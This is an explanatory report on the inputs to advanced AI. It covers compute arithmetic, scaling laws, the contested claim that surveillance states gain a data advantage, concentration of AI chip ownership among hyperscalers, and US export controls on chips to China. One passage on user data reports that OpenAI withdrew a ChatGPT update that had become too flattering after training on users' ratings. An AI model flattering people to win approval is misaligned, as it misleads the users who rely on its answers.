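# Who holds advanced AI capability: compute, people, and the data advantage of surveillance states

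## The inputs to advanced AI and the claim about surveillance data

Developers need computing power, data and skilled people to build advanced artificial intelligence, all of which require a great deal of money. Most of the leading systems come from companies in the United States and China. Since about 2018, a number of investors, scholars and foreign-policy experts have argued that China has an advantage in data because its government and companies record so much of what its 1.4 billion people do. The strength of this argument depends on the role data plays in building an AI system, and on whether a state's records are the kind of data that developers lack.

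### Models and training

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a person's name. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has tens or hundreds of billions of them, which start out random and are then set by training. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly. It then repeats this with the next example.

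Language models process text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. In pretraining, the longest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label the examples. Many other models need labelled data, in which people or software have added the answer the model should learn, such as the name of the person in a photograph. Street camera footage comes without names, but a register of identity photographs has a name for every face, so a developer of facial recognition can use it almost as it is.

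Pretraining alone does not make a useful assistant. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the data each stage of training needs. Pretraining takes trillions of raw tokens. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, takes millions of problems with known solutions, or simulated environments to practise in. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

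A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in the world at a given time. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The capability gap is the time by which one country's or company's best model trails another's. In *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an estimate by Kai-Fu Lee, an AI entrepreneur and former president of Google China, that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind the biggest American companies' models in November 2026.

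### The arithmetic of compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it either in chips or in operations, and the usual unit of operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A simple rule gives the compute that a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Producing the model's output takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those the rule counts only the active parameters.

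Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a benchmark, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so this estimate assumes 40%. A GPU cluster is a group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one training run. At 40% of rated speed, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The same calculation works for other chips once their rated speed is converted into H100-equivalents, with a chip twice as fast counting as two.

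The text for this run takes up about 80 terabytes at one byte per character, which would fit on four large hard drives. Storing it is trivial compared with owning 20,000 chips, but finding 20 trillion tokens worth training on is much harder than storing them.

Money pays for chips, electricity, salaries and labelling, which favours the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), whose chip holdings are far larger than those of most other buyers. Chinese firms can't simply buy all the chips they can afford, because US export controls restrict which chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to China and some other countries. Skilled people determine how much a company gets out of its chips. They choose the model's design, filter the training text and run the many small experiments that come before a large training run. Lee told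 Fortune that American companies have good reasons to spend more, including attracting the best researchers and giving them enough compute to experiment (Quiroz-Gutierrez).

### What additional data buys

The best-known account of the trade between model size and data dates from 2022. Until then developers had mostly spent extra compute on bigger models and left the amount of text at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that habit by training more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula:

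L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict the next word perfectly. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

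"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by building a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. More data therefore helped a great deal when developers had been using too little of it.

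The same formula shows how the benefit of more data tails off. Each doubling of D multiplies the data term by 2^−β. With the original estimate of β, 0.2849, a doubling shrinks the term by about 18%. That estimate was faulty because the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, refitted the curve and got 0.3658, or a reduction of about 22% per doubling. The corrected fit also agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the faulty one implied about 70.

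The 22% reduction applies only to the data term, which is a small part of the loss. With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a predicted loss of about 1.97. E accounts for 1.82 of this, the size term for 0.08 and the data term for 0.075. Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.017, which is less than 1%. Doubling it again, to 5.6 trillion, lowers it by 0.013. These gains are worth having because small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability, but each doubling of the text at a fixed model size also doubles the compute required.

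This last point applies directly to any country with plenty of data but few chips. A developer with fixed compute can train on more tokens only by making the model smaller, and however much text it adds, the loss can't fall below E plus the size term. ARI writes that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". That is a little too strict, since developers can trade size against data over some range, but a surplus of one input soon stops making up for a shortage of another.

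The exact percentages are out of date. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run. The model in the example above has 200 tokens per parameter.

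A more basic limit of the formula is that it assumes any added data is of the same kind. D is a count of tokens from one mixture of text, and no term measures how relevant the data is to the task. ARI puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at over 700 million. At a modest four megabits per second each, they would produce 80 terabytes, the size of the whole training text in the example, in about a quarter of a second. Almost none of that footage would help a model write software or answer a question about contract law, though some of it could be very useful for a system that recognises pedestrians. Comparing countries by the volume of their data therefore tells us little unless the task is specified.

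### The data-advantage claim

A data advantage, if there is one, is better AI that results from access to data that rivals cannot get or replace. The best-known version of the claim is Lee's. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he called data the new oil and added that "China is the new Saudi Arabia" (quoted in a profile of him in The Wire China). *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported that he made the same comparison at the China Development Forum on 16 September 2018 and predicted there that China would draw level with the United States in AI within five years. At Stanford, he compared China to OPEC instead.

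Lee supported the slogan by arguing, in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. The algorithms were widely known, he said, so success depended on speed, execution, capital and access to a large amount of data. He thought top scientists mattered less in such a period. "Young AI engineers will suffice" for most applications, he said in the talk covered by Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* To show the size of the advantage, he told CBS News that people in China ordered takeaway food 10 times as much as Americans, paid by phone 50 times as much and rented shared bicycles 300 times as much.

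These examples are all commercial records, which companies hold because customers use their apps, and which are useful for predicting what those customers will do next. None involves state surveillance. Other writers applied the argument to government. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) summarised what was by then the conventional story in American defence circles, that the United States restrains itself in collecting data, China does not, and so China's AI will become more powerful.

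"Surveillance state" is the usual term for a country in China's position, and *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Xiao, 2019) applies it to China under President Xi Jinping. To avoid deciding in advance which countries qualify, this report defines it as a state that routinely collects data on most of its population with few enforceable limits. The definition does not depend on whether the government is elected. An elected government qualifies if its agencies keep records on nearly everyone and no court or regulator can stop them, while a dictatorship too poor or too disorganised to keep such records does not.

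In its strongest form the claim has three steps:

1. The state collects more data about people and places than its rivals can or will.
2. Developers of AI get access to that data.
3. The data improves the models that matter, by more than rivals can make up in other ways.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, make the fullest case for all of this in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They point to Chinese cities competing to install road sensors and cameras, and to surveys that found the Chinese public far more willing than Americans to share personal data. They report that the Communist Party gave the country's top four facial-recognition firms access to a database of over 1.4 billion citizen photos, and they cite an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese firms had a million times more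 face images than American ones. As evidence of results, they note that Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international facial-recognition competition. They also give a reason why rivals could not catch up, which Lee's oil comparison does not. American law and public opinion stood in the way, they argue, and San Francisco had just banned the technology.

For facial recognition, this is a serious argument. Identity photographs are labelled data for exactly this task, and economists have since found evidence in police contracts that access to government data helped Chinese firms, as Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reported. The argument is harder to extend to AI in general. Competition results show that Chinese firms were good at recognising faces, but they don't show how much of that ability came from data, and they don't measure ability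 in language, science or code.

Allison and Schmidt partly anticipated this. They wrote that China would have the advantage if the next decade brought mainly implementation, because the quantity of good data would decide the outcome, but that the United States would have it if there were breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning. They also held that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". The decade brought large language models, whose training needs enormous amounts of compute and text from the open internet. The economist Roach (2023) observed that China had assumed a structural advantage from abundant data and weak privacy protection, and that models which benefit from the free flow of ideas now put its leaders in a dilemma. Lee told Fortune in November 2026 that the United States is "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

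The claim is still made, but the kind of data it refers to has changed. ARI restated it after the US government published its AI Action Plan in 2025. Some of its evidence concerns the text that language models need. American developers faced at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data, compared with about five in China, and many Chinese websites block foreign visitors while Chinese firms can read American sites fairly freely. Neither of these advantages depends on surveillance. ARI also cites the 700 million cameras and the billion internet users, and concludes that China can likely produce more data relevant to pretraining than the United States. It names no general-purpose model that surveillance data has improved. In July 2026, Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, described a national drive to build up Chinese-language text for training,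 which analysts considered a "more winnable" contest than the one over chips. This version of the argument concerns the right kind of data for a language model and does not rely on surveillance.

### Sheehan's five dimensions of data

Much of this confusion comes from treating data as a single substance, like oil, of which a country has more or less. Matt Sheehan, then at the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, challenged that idea in *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He compared data to labour, where workers' skills and mobility matter as much as their number. He judged China and the United States on five dimensions of data. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* summarised the result as a tie on quantity, with each country ahead on two of the other four dimensions.

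| Dimension | What it refers to | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users the data comes from | Neither | WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China; Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world |
| Depth | How many sides of each user's life the data covers | China | City dwellers ordered meals, rode bicycles and booked appointments through their phones |
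| Quality | How accurate, well structured and well stored the data is | United States | Records were more reliable, and more of them were in consistent digital formats |
| Diversity | How varied the people in the data are | United States | A mixed population at home and users in many countries, with many languages |
| Access | Whether developers can get data from public spaces | China | City governments and police shared camera data with private firms |

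The tie on data quantity would have surprised most readers of Lee's book. China's population gives its companies an advantage only when companies draw all their users from their home country, and Facebook and Google had long had users abroad.

When IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether Chinese companies really had more data than Google, he granted that Google probably had more users but replied that a homogeneous set of users may be worth more, since Google's data from Estonia may not help its work in India. Lee therefore sees a weakness in the diversity that Sheehan counts as a strength. Both can be right because they have different products in mind. A service that recommends restaurants in Shanghai benefits from many detailed records of similar people. A facial-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces, to use Sheehan's example, may work poorly in Ethiopia or Norway. Frontier models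 have to work across subjects and languages, so they are much closer to Sheehan's case than to Lee's.

Sheehan gave China a clear lead in access, the dimension closest to the surveillance claim, but noted that many of the cameras had no AI attached, and many of those that did could not store their data well or combine it with other systems. He also considered inaccurate data common in Chinese public and private datasets. If officials had entered false pollution readings for years, for example, a model trained on those readings to forecast smog would learn the wrong pattern. Access to a state's data therefore does not guarantee that developers get data of good quality.

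Sheehan called his judgements a "relatively subjective" snapshot, and he measured none of the dimensions. Each country leads on two dimensions and they tie on one, but this doesn't establish an overall winner because the importance of each dimension depends on the application. His scheme is still more useful than the oil comparison because it requires anyone who claims an advantage to specify which property of the data produces it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, objected to the oil comparison partly on political grounds. She told the South China Morning Post that the supposed advantage was a myth and was helping to bolster arguments against privacy regulation in the United States.

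Sheehan also wrote that reinforcement learning without human data could make data from users less important and raise the value of advanced semiconductors and research talent, if such methods proved widely applicable. By 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a program called AlphaGo Zero that had mastered the board game Go by reinforcement learning on games it generated itself, with no human games to learn from. Reinforcement learning on tasks is now one of the three main stages of training a model, according to ARI.

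## How a few companies came to own most AI chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop leading frontier models, own very few of the chips they use and rent most of them from cloud companies, mainly these five.

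### How Epoch AI counts the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, and the hyperscalers rarely say how many they have. Epoch therefore estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers.

Nvidia makes most of these chips, so the estimate depends heavily on who bought from Nvidia. To work that out, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's remarks to investors with financial analysts' estimates. For most of 2025, Nvidia reported that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 19%. Data centres accounted for about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21% (19 ÷ 0.88). Epoch attributes roughly that share of the chips to Microsoft.

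Epoch checks its estimates against capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. If Meta had still been buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output in 2025, as it did in 2024, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch considered that unlikely and raised its 2025 estimate for Meta to about 13%. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium, which Epoch assigns to their designers.

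Epoch converts all the chips to H100-equivalents using their top speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median result.

Google owns far more AI computing power than any other company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of these. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, partly because of US export controls.

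According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the count leaves out chips smuggled into China, groups many smaller owners under "Other", and records a chip when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Rated speed is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while rated compute had grown 2.6 times.

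The 71% figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI has also published the result as about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight percentage points, so the increase is better established than the exact share.

The share may have changed since. Epoch estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the chips counted at the end of 2025 will make up well under half of all those sold by the end of 2026. Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mostly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic, and it shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. But the hyperscalers have also greatly increased their spending.

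### The move from public to private machines

Companies did not always have the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It includes systems that used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine that scientists in many fields shared. By March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built to develop its own models. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI, and has opened a second site nearby.

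| | Summit | Colossus | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | January 2019 | March 2025 | August 2026 |
| Owner | US government | xAI | SpaceXAI |
| Size | 27,648 chips | 200,000 chips | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
| Cost | About $200 million | About $7 billion | About $35.8 billion |
| Power | 13 MW | About 300 MW | 946 MW |

The figures in the last column come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and are not quite comparable with the others. The cost figure covers all capital costs of the site, while Pilz and colleagues counted only hardware. The power figure covers only computing equipment, while theirs includes cooling and other overheads.

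Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Each year, owners used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware costs rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, and power needs doubled annually. More recent records suggest that growth has sped up. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

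As the machines grew, governments and universities fell behind. Companies' share of the computing performance in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to a cycle in which investment paid for better AI systems, which attracted users and then more investment. Public laboratories have no such income and depend on budgets that grow slowly.

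The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so it can't be used to rank companies. The finding that ownership has shifted to private companies is more reliable. Governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do, so the missing private systems, if anything, make the shift look smaller than it was.

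### Owning, renting and developing

Often one company owns a cluster and another trains models on it. At Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, SpaceXAI owns the chips and its competitor Anthropic uses them. Epoch's records of large sites show several combinations of owner and user.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
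| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |

The first site in the table is also the largest by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, more than the average electricity demand of the city of San Diego.

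For a frontier developer, the more useful figure is the compute it can use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
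| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business. OpenAI's range is narrower because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

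The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38% of them. With a six-month delay, the total would be 12 million and their share about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that their share was probably less than half. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers, models for images or biology, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

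Owning chips has not guaranteed a leading model. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon also own enormous numbers of chips, but Epoch judges their AI labs to be much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Anthropic reached the frontier almost entirely on rented chips. Compute was scarce for all of these companies, but a developer with enough money from investors and customers could rent it from a willing owner.

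Renting out chips gives their owners influence over the AI developers that use them. In October 2026, before its first public sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. It warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from the compute it rents (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has depended even more on a single supplier. In 2025, it paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

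### Contracts for future compute

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the value of signed contracts for compute that suppliers have yet to deliver. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted these contracts as of November 2026. OpenAI had $730.4 billion, Anthropic had $671.5 billion, and Microsoft was third with $70.9 billion. The largest suppliers are Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

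These are face values, so they include money the buyer may never spend. For Anthropic's commitments alone, Forlini counted $542–567 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $630 billion in seven contracts and calculated that 70% of that can't be canceled. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. All three used the same filing, so their totals differ because of which leases, options and later purchases each included.

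Current spending is much smaller but rising quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, Tully reported, because its suppliers had bought the machines. Anthropic now plans to depend less on those suppliers by buying some chips itself and leasing data centres that other companies build and run.

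Developers also sign contracts in units of power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 26 gigawatts under contract to OpenAI in July 2026, almost 14 times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. In August OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Much of this capacity has not been built. Air Street Press also tracked orders for one recent generation of Nvidia chips and found that owners had installed less than 5% of them, while about 80% had only been announced.

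### The cost of staying at the frontier

Many organisations can afford to train a model of moderate size. The earlier example, 17 days on 20,000 H100s, takes about eight million chip-hours, or about $20 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive frontier run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover electricity and the wear on the hardware during the run itself. In an earlier study of the full cost of developing a model, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy.

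The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and split it about evenly between research and serving users, so its research compute cost about $8 billion. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, of which research would take about $25 billion at the same split.

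The owners of the data centres spend more again.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $110 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $90 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $110 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI. Alphabet's plan appears in GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), and Fortune reported the other three in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion in one year, though some of that money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

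Few public bodies can spend on this scale. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had a budget of about $9 billion in 2024, and Colossus 2 alone cost about four times that. A university could perhaps raise the money for one frontier run, but it could not pay for the years of experiments researchers need to learn how to design one. Renting chips removes the need to build a data centre but leaves most of the expense, and universities then have to compete for chips with companies that sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

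National machines are small compared with the largest company ones. Germany's JUPITER has about 23,500 Nvidia chips, according to Air Street Press, against 200,000 at Colossus 1. Some governments have larger plans. South Korea has announced a programme of 260,000 chips, and the Saudi company HUMAIN one of up to 600,000. A government with enough money can therefore buy chips on this scale if the United States allows the export and the country can supply the electricity. An organisation can also compete while spending far less by copying methods others have worked out, as several Chinese developers have done.

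### Data from users

The companies that serve AI models also collect large amounts of data from their users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. If each typed 500 tokens a week, they would produce about 31 trillion tokens a year, more than the 20 trillion that a large training run might use.

OpenAI may train on only part of this. Its 2025 terms let it train on conversations in the consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on data from business customers or from developers who built products on its models. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it asked consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Meta trains on adults' public posts and on conversations with its assistant, although people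 in Europe can object.

User data is most clearly valuable in advertising and recommendation. When someone watches one video and skips the next, the platform gets labelled data for predicting what that person will watch, and no one else has it. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, and outside estimates suggest that advertising and recommendation systems took about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. This data gives Meta an advantage in advertising, but the company still had to catch up in frontier models.

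A small amount of well-chosen user data has made a large difference to language models. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained a model to follow instructions using tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from customers. OpenAI paid contractors to write good answers to some of the prompts and to rank the model's answers to others. People preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

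Training on users' raw reactions can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

The developers publish too little to show how much user data improves their current models, but competition between them offers a rough guide. Anthropic has kept pace with OpenAI while serving far fewer consumers. Tully reported that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, and developers normally exclude such customers' data from training. A very large consumer audience therefore does not seem necessary for a frontier model, though it brings in revenue that pays for compute.

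### Few developers and the governance of AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Because ownership is also concentrated, a regulator that wants to know who is training the most capable models needs to ask only a few companies.

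Epoch's own work supports the claim about detection. Its staff find data centres with satellite images, permits and company announcements, and estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They believe about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 they had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government that could demand documents and send inspectors would presumably do better. But detection may become harder if companies spread training runs over several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect them to do because any one site will lack enough power.

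In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could limit rivals' access to compute and talent, make it costly for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. Anthropic told investors about some of the same risks. Control within a company can also be concentrated in a few people. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely.

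Large contracts also make regulation harder. According to AIStockWire, all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in AI compute contracts comes from a single deal with OpenAI. If a government ordered OpenAI to stop training a dangerous model and OpenAI's revenue fell, Oracle and its lenders would suffer too, so they would have reason to oppose the order.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Regulators can find large clusters because the sites are huge and few companies make the chips, which would still be true if fifty companies owned the clusters instead of five. Governments could therefore monitor compute and still try to spread its ownership. The case for having few developers is stronger for agreements, such as a shared limit on training, because each extra developer is another party that has to accept the limit and might break it. But a small group that can agree on safety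 can also agree on prices, or on rules that keep newcomers out.

AI compute could soon become more concentrated among a few developers. Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together use 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that such growth can last, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and would have to more than double every year to sustain it.

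## China's supply of AI chips under export controls

Chinese companies are short of AI chips because US rules limit what they can buy and Chinese factories can't yet make enough to fill the gap. The rules have changed almost every year since 2022. Chinese developers also get compute from smugglers and from data centres abroad, so legal sales alone understate how much compute they have.

### The controls since 2022

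In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China, and it refused nearly all applications. The requirement applied only to chips that reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

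Nvidia therefore made the H800, which had the H100's score but slower links, and sold it in China. A year later the department dropped the link test, which ended those sales. It also began to consider computing speed per unit of chip area, so that companies couldn't get round the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored only 2,368. It calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it better suited to running a trained model.

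China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence for those as well, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Three months later the Trump administration reversed its policy, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then the Chinese government had its own objections to the H20, and restricted imports of it.

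| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Licences normally refused |

A second set of controls covers the tools and components used to make chips. The United States has restricted sales of tools for advanced chip production since 2022. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important tools, have added their own restrictions. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component required in every leading AI chip.

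### H200 licences in 2026

The H200, released in 2023, has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. It is a generation behind Blackwell, the family that includes the B200. President Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of the revenue, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

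In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that lets officials consider each application to export certain chips to China on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The seller has to show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half of the manufacturer's U.S. sales of that chip.

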